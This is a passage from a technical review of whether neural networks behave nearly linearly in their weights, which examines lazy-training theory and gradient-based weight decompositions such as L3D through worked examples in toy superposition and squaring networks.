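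A wide network can stay close to linear well beyond its first activation boundary, as the calculation for changes to the weights shows. With the movement spread evenly, the first of m hidden units crosses at about R = 2.5/√m, which is 0.25 for 100 units and 0.025 for 10,000. But each crossing changes the output's slope along the path by only 1/m, compared with a total slope of about one half. The relative error reaches 5% at R = 1.25 in the narrower network, after about 5 crossings, and at R = 12.5 in the wider one, after about 500. Increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 units therefore makes the region where the gradient is exact ten times smaller but the region where it is accurate to 5% ten times larger.

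### Do practical networks train in the lazy regime?

All this theory starts from random weights, so it applies to a trained network only if training stays within the region where the network is nearly linear. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training, in which the network and its linear approximation at the starting weights follow nearly the same path until training stops.

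Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training depends less on the number of weights than on the scale of the output. If a model's output is multiplied by a large number, the model can fit the data with tiny weight changes, over which it is close to linear. The factor by which a layer divides its output has a similar effect. In the network above, when the output is divided by √m, each pre-activation has to shift by only 1/√m to change the output by 0.5. When it is divided by m, each has to shift by 1, so the relative error is about 37% at any width. Liu and colleagues object that rescaling doesn't explain why standard wide networks are linear, since the curvature of these networks is small without it. Both groups agree that having many weights is not enough to make a network close to linear.

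To test whether lazy training could explain the success of real networks, Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also had low training accuracy, at 61.0% and 55.0%, which the paper attributes to linear models that were hard to optimise, so the gap partly reflects slow training. Even so, the ordinary networks clearly did something that their linear approximations did not.

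Later work mostly supports this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes practical networks as often far from the lazy limit, with the starting scale, learning rate and width together determining the regime. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) examines grokking, in which a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has fitted its training data. It finds that the network's internal representations are already changing well before the jump, which could not happen if the kernel were fixed.

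For language models, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, found that less lazy training was also more efficient. Each of a transformer's L layers adds its result to a running total, and the paper compares multiplying that result by 1/√L with multiplying it by 1/L. In a simple layer made of two multiplied weights, the 1/√L rule makes the nonlinear part of each update shrink relative to the linear part as 1/√L, much as width does in the calculation above. Under the 1/L rule, the ratio stays the same at any depth. They pretrained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. At that size and the best shape, the 1/L rule used 11.8% less compute than a standard recipe, while the 1/√L rule used 19.6% more. With 179 layers, the 1/L rule used 34.4% less and the 1/√L rule 23.7% more.

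Dey and colleagues measured laziness only in a toy model one unit wide, so nonlinearity may not be the whole reason for the savings. The 1/L rule also lets engineers reuse learning rates from shallow models in deep ones. Still, the result suggests that larger models won't automatically become more linear, because developers can choose scaling rules that prevent it.

A network that left the lazy regime during training may still be close to linear around its final weights, where researchers compute attributions. Fine-tuning, which continues training from these weights on a new task, gives some evidence. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends tangent-kernel theory to pretrained starting weights, and two other papers have measured how well a tangent-kernel description fits fine-tuning.

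*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the kernel while fine-tuning language models on financial sentiment. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with small low-rank additions to its weights (LoRA), the kernel's cosine similarity to its starting value was 0.96 after the first pass through the data and above 0.999 after each of the next nine. The model could still be less linear than these values suggest, because cosine similarity ignores any overall growth in the gradients, and even at 0.999, two kernels of equal size can differ by about 4%. The kernel also sums over all the trained weights, so it can stay nearly constant while the gradient for one small component changes a lot.

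Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared outputs instead of kernels. They fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter model RoBERTa-base alongside a linear approximation of it, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. On film-review classification, a moderate penalty cut the distance moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.2%. But the gap between the two models' outputs fell only from 2.79 to 2.30. If the gap came only from curvature at the pretrained weights, this roughly sevenfold cut in distance should have reduced it about fiftyfold. However, the two models train separately and end at different weights, so the gap also includes differences in what they learned and doesn't cleanly measure how well the gradient predicts the effect of a given weight change.

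### The overparameterisation conjecture

Chrisman and colleagues suggest that local gradients succeed because networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have spare weights. Large models may have wider basins of low loss around the trained weights, and more degenerate directions, along which the weights can move without affecting the loss. On this view, the success of gradients depends on how networks are trained today. Chrisman and colleagues warn that a future training method might pack subnetworks so tightly that no spare weights remain.

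Spare room, meaning many directions that don't affect a network's output on a given input, explains selectivity better than magnitude. If a network has spare room, a component that is inactive on that input can plausibly stay inactive over a long move. But researchers also want to predict the effect of directions that do change the output, and they can infer little from a wide basin about how close to linear the output is along those.

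The theory also doesn't support the conjecture in its general form. In the calculations above, linearity depends on width, on scale and on how many units share a change, and none of these is the same as having spare weights. Chrisman and colleagues report that local gradients "clearly work well" in their toy models, which is a further difficulty for the conjecture because one of those models has just ten units in each of its four hidden layers. Something other than width must explain that result, perhaps the training data, in which only a few inputs are active at a time.

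Even for a fixed number of weights, the amount of training may matter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) proves, for a simple network of two multiplied weight matrices, that adding random noise to the weights does steadily more damage as pretraining continues. If large language models behave similarly, the low-loss region around their trained weights could shrink with more pretraining.

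There is little direct evidence on model size. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports first-order errors on a sentiment task of 0.0076 for DeepSeek-LLM 7B, 0.018 for Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.0008 for Llama 2 13B and about 0.0007 for CodeLlama 34B. The two larger models have smaller errors, which fits the conjecture, but the four models come from different families and differ in much more than size. For tasks that use examples in a prompt, such as this one, the method takes gradients with respect to the prompt's embedding, so these errors probably describe changes to the input, not the weights.

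*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) comes closer to a test by using a first-order calculation to predict how language models respond when the small batches of text used in training are perturbed. Across models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction error typically grew as the perturbation's size to the power 1.92, close to the power of 2 expected from a smooth curve. The two largest models followed this pattern on computer code, web pages and Wikipedia, but the smallest followed it only on code. Its powers were 1.09 on web pages and 0.66 on Wikipedia.

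The accuracy of the predictions depended more on the type of text than on the size of the model. At the full perturbation, 87.5% of the predictions for code met the paper's standard of accuracy, compared with 37.5% for web pages and 41.7% for Wikipedia. If spare weights were the main reason the predictions held, model size should have mattered more. However, the models ranged only from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and perturbing a training batch moves a model's weights in whatever direction the optimiser takes, not along a component chosen by a researcher.

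## Changing one subnetwork in a toy ReLU network

Chrisman and colleagues report good results using gradients in a network with only two hidden dimensions, so width can't explain their success. They used gradients to find a parameter direction for each of the network's computations, then moved the weights a long way along one direction at a time and recorded which outputs changed. The network is small enough to work through by hand, so we can check which of the gradient's predictions hold for a large change, and why.

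### How L3D finds subnetworks

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) assumes that a network performs many separate computations and that each input uses only a few of them. Changing the weights for a computation that an input doesn't use should therefore not change the output on that input. L3D searches for a set of parameter directions, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient on any one input.

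Most networks have many outputs, but a gradient is simplest to take of a single number, so L3D uses the divergence between the network's output and a reference, which is its output on another, randomly drawn input. The gradient of this divergence shows how changing each weight would move the output towards the reference or away from it. Chrisman and colleagues also considered using a uniform output or an average output as a fixed reference. A uniform output ignores the training data and would favour subnetworks that produce unusually high or low values, while an average output may not resemble any output the network produces. All three references gave reasonable results in early, informal trials.

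The gradient, g, has one entry per weight. L3D multiplies it by a matrix called V-in, which gives one number per subnetwork, keeps the largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix, V-out, then turns the result back into one entry per weight:

rebuilt gradient = V-out × top-k(V-in × g)

Each column of V-out is one subnetwork, a direction v in parameter space. The selection runs over a whole batch at once. With 32 inputs and 5 subnetworks, there are 160 numbers, and the paper's setting of k = 0.1 keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values, so an input can use several subnetworks or none.

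Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

reconstruction loss = length of (g − rebuilt gradient) / length of g

and rescales every column of V-out to length 1 after each update. Because so few numbers survive the selection, the loss gets low only if each direction bundles together weights that regularly appear together in the gradients.

An unrestricted direction has as many entries as the network has weights, so storing a hundred of them would take a hundred times as much memory as the network. L3D therefore restricts each direction to low rank. A rank-1 change to a weight matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which takes 2,000 numbers for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix instead of a million. Chrisman and colleagues also expect separate computations to be low-rank, since each handles only a few features of the input.

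*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) points out that L3D reconstructs gradients rather than the weights themselves. If the subnetworks summed to the trained weights, subtracting one would remove its computation. But L3D's directions have length 1 and an arbitrary sign, so a researcher can't tell from a direction alone how far to move to remove a computation, or whether a positive δ strengthens it.

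L3D computes a local attribution called the impact score to find the inputs that rely on a subnetwork. The score is the absolute value of the subnetwork's entry in V-in × g, averaged over many random references.

### The intervention test

To test the directions, Chrisman and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs from the training distribution, computed f(x; W + δv) for one subnetwork v, and recorded the change in every output. They repeated this for each subnetwork and for a range of δ. If a subnetwork carries one computation, the outputs should change a lot for inputs that use it and very little for the rest.

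This tests selectivity, not magnitude, because it never compares the finite effects with the slope times δ. It also records the outputs instead of the divergence, so the curvature of the divergence does not affect the results.

### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest network they tested comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The input is a list of five numbers, called features, which the network has to pass through a hidden layer of two numbers. Each feature has an encoder vector, the pair of weights that carries it into the hidden layer, and a decoder vector, the pair that reads it out. The network then adds a bias to each output and applies a ReLU. In the version by Elhage and colleagues, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors share the same weights.

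Without the ReLU, such a network can do no better than store two features and drop the other three. The ReLU lets it store all five in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This helps only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. When one feature is active, the overlap produces small unwanted signals at the other outputs. The ReLU removes the negative signals, and a negative bias pushes small positive ones below zero so that the ReLU removes those too. Elhage and colleagues found that the five vectors formed a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time.

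Chrisman and colleagues trained their own version with five features, two hidden dimensions and the same sparsity, and decomposed it into five rank-1 subnetworks. Each subnetwork matched the encoder and decoder of a single feature, with its encoder part almost exactly parallel to the original. This decomposition is correct by the standard in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which treats each feature's column of weights as one true mechanism of this model because the network uses that column only when the feature is active.

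The reconstruction error was 19%. Since the loss is a ratio of lengths, only about 4% of the squared length is unexplained. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference on inputs with several active features. On those inputs, the gradient includes entries for how one feature's encoder affects another feature's output, and these entries belong to neither subnetwork. The top-k limit is probably not the cause, because it keeps 16 numbers and a batch of 32 inputs contains only about 8 active features on average.

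In the intervention test, moving along subnetwork 1 mainly changed the outputs for inputs in which feature 1 was active, and slightly changed them for inputs whose features overlapped with feature 1. Chrisman and colleagues could also fully "turn off" a computation by moving far enough that its output stayed at zero.

This result is easier to obtain than it may seem because of the mix of test inputs. If each feature is active 5% of the time, about 774 of the 1,000 inputs contain no active feature. On those inputs the hidden layer is zero, so changing the encoder or decoder weights cannot affect the output. About 50 inputs contain feature 1, and only about 81 have one of its two neighbours in the pentagon as their only active feature. Averaging over all 1,000 inputs would make a leak from the neighbours look much smaller than it is on the inputs where it occurs.

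### The pentagon by hand

An idealised version of the network shows where the effects come from. Its five vectors are unit vectors spaced 72° apart, each feature's encoder equals its decoder, and every bias is −0.35. Each output's pre-activation is then −0.35 plus the sum of the active features' values, each multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that feature's vector and the output's. The cosine is 1 for the output's own feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two.

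If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, its own output is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The two neighbouring outputs have pre-activations of 0.31 − 0.35 = −0.04, so they are off, though only just. The remaining two are at −1.16. (A trained network would use longer vectors to bring the first output closer to 1.)

Every output except the first is off, so the gradient on this input involves only the weights that produce output 1, which are feature 1's encoder and decoder vectors and one bias. The random reference doesn't change this, because the other outputs have a slope of zero whatever the reference contains. The reference only scales the gradient of output 1 or flips its sign. The decomposition is easy because nearly every input with any active feature has exactly one, and so provides the gradient of a single subnetwork.

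To intervene on subnetwork 1, multiply feature 1's encoder and decoder vectors by 1 + δ. Together the two vectors have length √2, so δ = 0.5 here corresponds to a move of about 0.71 along one of L3D's unit-length directions. With feature 1 at full strength, its output becomes

(1 + δ)² − 0.35, or zero if this is negative

The slope at the start is 2, so the gradient predicts a change of 2δ. At δ = 0.5, the predicted rise is 1.0 and the actual rise is 1.25.

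When only a neighbour, feature 2, is active at full strength, output 1 is off, so its attribution to subnetwork 1 is exactly zero. But output 1's decoder vector picks up 0.31 of feature 2, and the intervention multiplies this by 1 + δ. The pre-activation becomes 0.31(1 + δ) − 0.35, which passes zero at δ ≈ 0.13. At δ = 0.5, feature 2 leaks about 0.11 into an output that should be zero. Feature 1 also leaks into output 2 by the same amount, since its encoder vector has grown. The table gives the changes in output 1 for a range of δ.

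| δ | Feature 1 active, predicted | Feature 1 active, actual | Feature 2 active, predicted | Feature 2 active, actual |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1.0 | −2.00 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 0.58 |

The computation switches off at δ ≈ −0.41, where (1 + δ)² falls to 0.35. A researcher who relied on the gradient would stop too early, at δ = −0.325, where about 0.11 of the original output of 0.65 remains. At δ = −1 both vectors are zero, and beyond that they grow in the opposite direction. Output 1 comes back on at δ ≈ −1.59, because two reversed vectors have the same product as before. The two features on the far side of the pentagon start to leak into it earlier, at δ ≈ −1.43, because the reversal turns their cosine of −0.81 positive. The computation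 is therefore off, with no leakage, only between δ ≈ −0.41 and δ ≈ −1.43.

### Exact up to the corner?

Chrisman and colleagues expect local attributions in this model, among others, to be exact until a ReLU changes state. In the pentagon, this is false for the size of the effect. On an input with only feature 1 at full strength, output 1 stays on for every δ above −0.41, yet the predicted effect is a fifth too low at a δ of 0.5 and half the true effect at a δ of 2. The error is exactly δ² and comes from the product of the encoder and decoder weights.

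The network is linear in its inputs between corners, but it isn't linear in its weights, and an intervention on a subnetwork changes weights. Deep linear networks, which have several layers and no activation functions, are also nonlinear in their weights. A model that is linear in its weights has a convex loss under squared error. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear maps from input to output, yet fitting them is a non-convex problem. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) also lists non-convex loss among the properties they share with ordinary deep networks.

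The claim is approximately true for small moves. When the first leak starts, at δ ≈ 0.13, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.27 in output 1, and the actual rise is 0.28. The claim also holds exactly if it refers to selectivity, because an output with zero attribution in this pentagon is switched off and stays at zero until its own pre-activation reaches the ReLU's threshold.

Behavior after the corner depends on the product of the encoder and decoder weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) multiplies the encoder and decoder to get a five-by-five table of effective weights between features and outputs. The diagonal entries connect each feature to its own output. The others are interference weights, which the paper describes as essentially noise caused by the network's lack of space. The intervention multiplies feature 1's diagonal entry by (1 + δ)², because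 it scales both of the feature's vectors, but it multiplies the eight interference weights that involve feature 1 by only 1 + δ.

The intended effect therefore grows faster than the leak. For inputs at full strength, the leak in output 1 never exceeds about 9% of the intended change, however large δ is. If the intervention changes only the decoder vector, the product no longer matters, and the gradient predicts the intended effect exactly, at 0.5 for δ = 0.5. But the leak is still 0.11, which is 23% of the intended change, and the proportion rises towards 31% as δ grows. Changing both vectors makes the gradient's prediction of the effect's size less accurate but the intervention more selective, so good selectivity in the experiment isn't evidence that the network is close to linear.

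### Zero attribution on inputs that use the feature

The impact score can also be zero on inputs that contain feature 1. If the feature's strength is below 0.35, its output is off and the gradient is zero. At a strength of 0.3, raising δ to 0.5 increases the output from zero to about 0.33, three times the leak from a fully active neighbour. Strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, so the score is zero on about a third of the inputs with feature 1 alone. A zero attribution therefore doesn't distinguish inputs unrelated to a subnetwork from inputs that use it weakly.

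The gradient can also fail to predict the effect of large changes on inputs with two active features. Suppose features 1 and 3 are both at full strength. Their directions are 144° apart, so each pre-activation is 1 − 0.81 − 0.35 = −0.16, and the network outputs zero for both. Strengthening subnetwork 1 turns output 1 on at δ ≈ 0.12. Weakening it to δ = −0.41, the point at which feature 1 alone would switch off, raises output 3 from zero to 0.17 because feature 1 cancels less of feature 3. The gradient predicts no change in either case. Only about 2% of inputs in the experiment have two or more active features, but denser data would contain many more.

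### A trained pentagon and its biases

The bias of −0.35 was chosen for convenience and is just large enough to keep every neighbour's output at zero. Training leads to different values. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) solves the pentagon exactly for data in which only one feature is active at a time. Its solution has vectors of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. With these values, a fully active feature produces 1.09 at its own output and leaks 0.14 into each neighbour's. The leak disappears only for features weaker than about 0.67.

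The gradient therefore predicts part of the problem. For a neighbour at full strength, it predicts that δ = 0.5 will raise the leak by 0.21, which is exactly right because the output is already on and only its decoder vector affects it. For a neighbour at half strength, it predicts no increase, but the leak is about 0.04. The intended output rises by 1.71, compared with a predicted 1.37. These figures fit the experiment well, since inputs that overlapped with feature 1 changed slightly. In a trained pentagon, many of those changes would have had nonzero attributions from the start.

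The calculations so far hold the biases fixed, but Chrisman and colleagues include them in the decomposition. Raising the bias of an active output raises the output by the same amount, so the gradient of output 1 has an entry for its bias, and a learned direction may include it. Including the biases probably adds to the reconstruction error. The weight entries of the gradient shrink as the feature weakens, but the bias entry doesn't, so in the unit pentagon the gradients at full and half strength point about 19° apart, and no single direction can match both.

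A bias in the direction would also weaken selectivity. If output 1's bias rises by δ along with the two vectors, as the gradient at full strength would suggest, the leak from feature 2 starts at δ ≈ 0.03 instead of 0.13. At δ = 0.5 the leak reaches 0.61, about a third of the intended change of 1.75. Once δ passes 0.35, output 1 turns on even when the input is empty, which would affect all of the roughly 774 empty inputs. The small off-target effects in the experiment suggest that the learned directions contained little bias or that the strengthening moves were moderate. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the question in their own decomposition of this model by treating the biases as a separate component that is active on every input.

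### The two other near-linear models

Chrisman and colleagues decomposed two more networks of this kind but report no interventions on them. The first has 10 inputs, 5 hidden dimensions and 10 outputs, and learns to output fixed weighted sums of its inputs, with weights between 0 and 3. L3D split it into 10 rank-1 subnetworks, one per input feature, with an error of 6.4%. The weights recovered from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92). The second has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the features in a group are always active together. L3D had eight subnetworks available, assigned one to each group and left two unused.

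Intervening on the weighted-sum network would have been a harder test than intervening on the pentagon. Each subnetwork in the pentagon has its own encoder and decoder weights, so changing one leaves the others' weights unchanged. In the weighted-sum network, every feature contributes to nearly every output, and the subnetworks have to share decoder weights. Most outputs are also likely to be on whenever any feature is active, so a change to the shared weights would affect them directly instead of being zeroed by an inactive ReLU.

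## Changing one subnetwork in a GeLU network that squares its inputs

Chrisman and colleagues built another toy network to find the limits of L3D, and this time they tested interventions. The network takes five numbers between −1 and 1 and returns their squares. It has four hidden layers of ten GeLU units each, with 400 weights and 45 biases in total. As in the pentagon, each input feature is nonzero only 5% of the time.

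### Why squaring is a harder test

The pentagon's task, copying its inputs, is linear, and the ReLUs only clean up the interference. No linear network can square its inputs, because the best straight-line fit to x² between −1 and 1 is flat. The squaring network therefore depends on the bend in its GeLU units, which is where the gradient changes fastest. A subnetwork can also have entries in all five weight matrices, and the changes multiply when a signal passes through all five. A GeLU doesn't switch off as cleanly as a ReLU, so an output can still have a small slope along a subnetwork unrelated to it.

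Chrisman and colleagues also list this network among those whose computations share weights. That may be less of a difficulty than it sounds, because ten units per layer leave room for two units per feature, and two GeLU units are enough to make a rough square:

GeLU(x) + GeLU(−x) = x(2Φ(x) − 1)

This curve is symmetric and close to 0.8x² near zero. Multiplied by 1.465, it equals 1 at x = ±1 and 0.28 at x = ±0.5, where the true square is 0.25. The other layers could pass the result along or correct it. The network therefore had enough space to keep its five computations entirely separate, unlike the pentagon, which had five features in two dimensions. If it did keep them separate, moving any distance along a subnetwork confined to its own units would not affect the other outputs. Chrisman and colleagues do not report how much the five computations overlap.

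### The 32% reconstruction error

L3D split the network into five rank-2 subnetworks, each tracing the path from one input to its square. The reconstruction error was 32%, compared with 19% for the pentagon. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to k, the fraction of subnetwork scores that L3D keeps, which they left at 0.1 for all their toy models. With five subnetworks, L3D then keeps an average of half a subnetwork per sample, too few to rebuild every gradient in a batch if each one needs a subnetwork. They later write that k should probably have been at least 0.2, which allows one per sample.

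The limit is looser than this average suggests, because L3D pools the scores across a batch and many of the gradients are close to zero. In about 60% of pairs, the input and its random reference are both empty, which leaves almost nothing to rebuild. A given output should differ between the two only if its feature is active in at least one of them, which happens about 10% of the time. A batch of 32 therefore has about 16 differing outputs, and L3D keeps 16 scores. Some batches need more, but L3D then drops the smallest scores, which matter least. An error of 32% leaves about 10% of the squared length unexplained, which seems too much for the limit alone to cause.

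The two-unit squaring network suggests another cause. At x = 0.8 the slopes of its two units are 1.02 and −0.02, and at x = −0.8 they swap. The two inputs have the same square, but their gradients point about 95° apart, so no single direction can reconstruct both gradients. Raising the rank doesn't help, because a rank-2 subnetwork is still one direction. In a deeper network, positive and negative inputs can share the later layers, which would reduce the mismatch.

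Chrisman and colleagues also tried 3, 5, 10 and 15 subnetworks, all of rank 1. With three, L3D found only three of the five squares. The error fell as the number of subnetworks grew, and each still specialised in a single input and output, apart from a few that L3D never used. This fits the idea that one square needs several directions. But because k is a fraction, L3D also kept more scores per input, from 0.3 with three subnetworks to 1.5 with fifteen. Running five subnetworks with k = 0.2 would help show whether the error fell because of the extra subnetworks or the extra scores.

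### What the interventions moved

Chrisman and colleagues again moved the weights along one subnetwork at a time and recorded the outputs on 1,000 inputs. Each move had a large effect on that subnetwork's own output and a minor effect on the others. When they moved the weights "far enough", the predictions for other samples began to change too, but they write that the ratio of relevant to irrelevant change "remains very high". They don't give a figure for the ratio. They also don't report repeating the test on networks trained from different random starts or comparing the results with moves in random directions.

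A change can be selective across outputs without being selective across inputs. As in the pentagon, a direction that includes output 1's bias could move output 1 even on empty inputs, and a plot of changes by output wouldn't show this. Chrisman and colleagues report both kinds of selectivity, but only in words.

It is also somewhat unclear which inputs the interventions used. The network was trained on numbers from −1 to 1, but the caption to the main plot gives the pentagon's input distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. This wording may have been carried over from the earlier plot. If the caption is accurate, the interventions never covered negative inputs, for which the network may use different units.

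### How a high ratio can hide a leak

The two-unit square also shows how selectivity can weaken with distance. Suppose an earlier layer passes the two units z = x₁ + 0.1x₂ instead of x₁ alone, so that they pick up a tenth of feature 2. (The amount is arbitrary.) If an intervention multiplies the incoming and outgoing weights of both units by 1 + δ, output 1 becomes

1.465 × (1 + δ) × [GeLU((1 + δ)z) + GeLU(−(1 + δ)z)]

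The table gives the change in output 1 when only one feature is active, at a value of 1. The last column is the actual change for feature 1 divided by the actual change for feature 2.

| δ | Feature 1, predicted | Feature 1, actual | Feature 2, predicted | Feature 2, actual | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | −5.42 | −2.00 | −0.070 | −0.023 | 86 |
| −1 | −2.71 | −1.00 | −0.035 | −0.012 | 86 |
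| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.86 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 67 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 4.59 | 0.035 | 0.081 | 57 |
| 4 | 10.84 | 35.62 | 0.140 | 1.391 | 26 |

The 10% overlap produces a leak of only about 1% at the start, because 0.1 squared is 0.01. A curved target can therefore make selectivity easier even though it makes the size of the effect harder to predict.

At δ = 4 the leak is 1.39, which is ten times what the gradient predicts and more than the largest square the network is supposed to produce. The ratio is still high, at 26, only because the intended effect has grown to 35.62. To judge whether the other outputs are still usable, a researcher needs to know the absolute size of the leak as well as the ratio.

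In the negative rows, output 1 is zero only at δ = −1, whereas in the pentagon it stayed off over a range of δ. Below δ = −1 it turns negative, and at δ = −2 the network returns −1 instead of 1. Chrisman and colleagues remark that turning off a computation is less straightforward in models with more complex loss landscapes, which may partly explain the difference.

### Moving two subnetworks at once

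In a further experiment, Chrisman and colleagues moved along two subnetworks together, over a grid of distances. They found little interference, with the relevant outputs moving "relatively independently". A measure from Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, would put a number on this. They studied what happens when researchers fine-tune a model on several tasks separately and then add the resulting weight changes together. Their disentanglement error, rewritten for two subnetworks, is

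error(δ₁, δ₂) = average of |f(x; W + δ₁v₁) − f(x; W + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂)| over inputs that use only feature 1, plus the same average with 1 and 2 exchanged

The original measure counts changed classifications, but an absolute difference is better suited to a network that squares its inputs. A direction that has no effect gets a perfect score, so the error means little without the size of the intended effect.

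Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured this error in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when they scaled both weight changes beyond their original length. But CLIP was not in a linear regime. When they added the weight changes for eight tasks to the smallest model, it reached an average accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 57.1% for its linear approximation with the same changes. Weight directions can therefore stay fairly selective over distances at which the gradient predicts the size of the effect poorly. The squaring network may be another example, but confirming this would require predicted effect sizes, which are not available.

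Sharing features makes interference more likely. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that two tasks don't interfere if they rely on separate features and the network is close to linear, but note that this guarantee fails once the tasks share a feature. If the squaring network used separate units for each square, the grid experiment would have shown little interference whether or not the gradient was accurate.

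Sparse inputs also make interference hard to see. Only two or three of 1,000 random inputs contain both features of a given pair, so the experiment barely tests whether two computations interfere with each other when both are in use.

### Choosing random directions for comparison

A random direction of equal length can be a weak control. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) took 72 altered prompts on which a language model failed and moved an activation halfway towards its value on the original prompt. This raised the correct answer's margin by 2.153, while random changes of the same length raised it by 0.013. Most random directions in a large space do very little, so a larger effect than theirs doesn't show that a direction carries only one computation.

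*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses stricter controls to test a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector, built from 128 pairs of contrasting examples, was meant to make Qwen3-14B agree less readily with users. It shifted the measured behaviour by 4.23, and none of 320 random directions had as large an effect. Luo and colleagues then rebuilt the vector 320 times, each time reversing a random selection of the pairs. Four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. A control built in the same way as the tested direction provides a stricter test than a random one, but it may contain part of the tested direction, so they recommend reporting how closely the two align.

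They also chose the strength of each vector so that all of them disturbed the model equally on unrelated text, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, first tried a single threshold for the effect of every direction, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70. Some directions never reached the threshold and others passed it almost at once, so they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

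### A stronger test

The squaring network is small enough that a much fuller test would take little compute. For every subnetwork, input and output, a researcher could multiply the slope at the trained weights by δ and compare the result with the measured change over a fine grid of δ. The slope should be that of the output itself, not of the curved divergence that L3D uses. For the subnetwork's own output, this comparison would show the range of δ over which the response is approximately linear. For the other outputs, it would show whether those with near-zero slopes stay unchanged. Any change in these other outputs should be reported in absolute terms, alongside the average square of an active feature, which is one third.

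The grid should cover both signs of δ, because the sign of an L3D direction is arbitrary and the output can respond very differently to δ and −δ. If an output is linear in δ, its changes at δ and −δ add up to zero, but in the two-unit square the changes at ±1 add up to 3.59.

At each δ, the researcher should also count how many of the 40 hidden units' pre-activations have changed sign. Selectivity is much more impressive if it holds when a dozen have changed sign than when none have, because an intervention that changes no signs may have been too small to test it.

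The controls should include random directions with the same length and rank in each weight matrix as the subnetwork. The researcher should also adjust δ for these directions until the total change across all outputs equals the subnetwork's, then measure how much of that change falls on one output. If a direction affected all outputs equally, each would receive about a fifth of the change. For a stricter control, the researcher could average gradients from randomly chosen inputs and reduce the result to rank 2, similar to how Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged differences between randomly paired activations.

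Inputs with two, three and five active features should be tested as a separate set. Such inputs were rare in training, so the experiment should either measure the network's errors on them before any intervention or train a second network on denser data. Repeating the experiment with several random initializations would show whether one network happened to separate its computations unusually well. Narrowing the hidden layers to fewer than five units would make it much harder for the network to keep its computations in separate units.

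This evidence does not yet extend to the larger models in the same paper. Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to one block of a small language model trained on children's stories and one block of an image classifier, with reconstruction errors of 40% and 23%. They ranked the logits each subnetwork affects by their slope at δ = 0 and never moved the weights. For one subnetwork, the most affected texts all end in "Thank", and the logit with the steepest slope is "you". This computation is plausible, but the effect of a large change along the subnetwork is unknown. Two months later, Bushnaq and colleagues, who included two of the same three researchers, called first-order attributions "often a poor approximation" of causal ones. A simple first test would be to move the weights along this subnetwork and check whether the prediction of "you" after "Thank" changes while predictions elsewhere stay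 the same.

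## Replacing gradients by removal tests: three methods for decomposing weights

L3D learns its subnetworks from gradients, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a large change along one of them is selective. Another line of work builds the large change into training. The first method, from January 2025, used the gradient to estimate the effect of removing a component. Two later methods, from June 2025 and 2026, replaced this estimate with actual removals. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey worked on all three.

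### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits a network's trained weights W into components that sum to W. Each component has one entry per weight. Unlike an L3D direction, an APD component P has a meaningful length and sign, so subtracting it from W, a move of δ = −1 along P, removes a definite part of the network.

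Training also pushes the components to be simple, meaning low-rank and confined to few layers, and to need only a few of their number on any one input. To find the few that matter on an input x, APD computes

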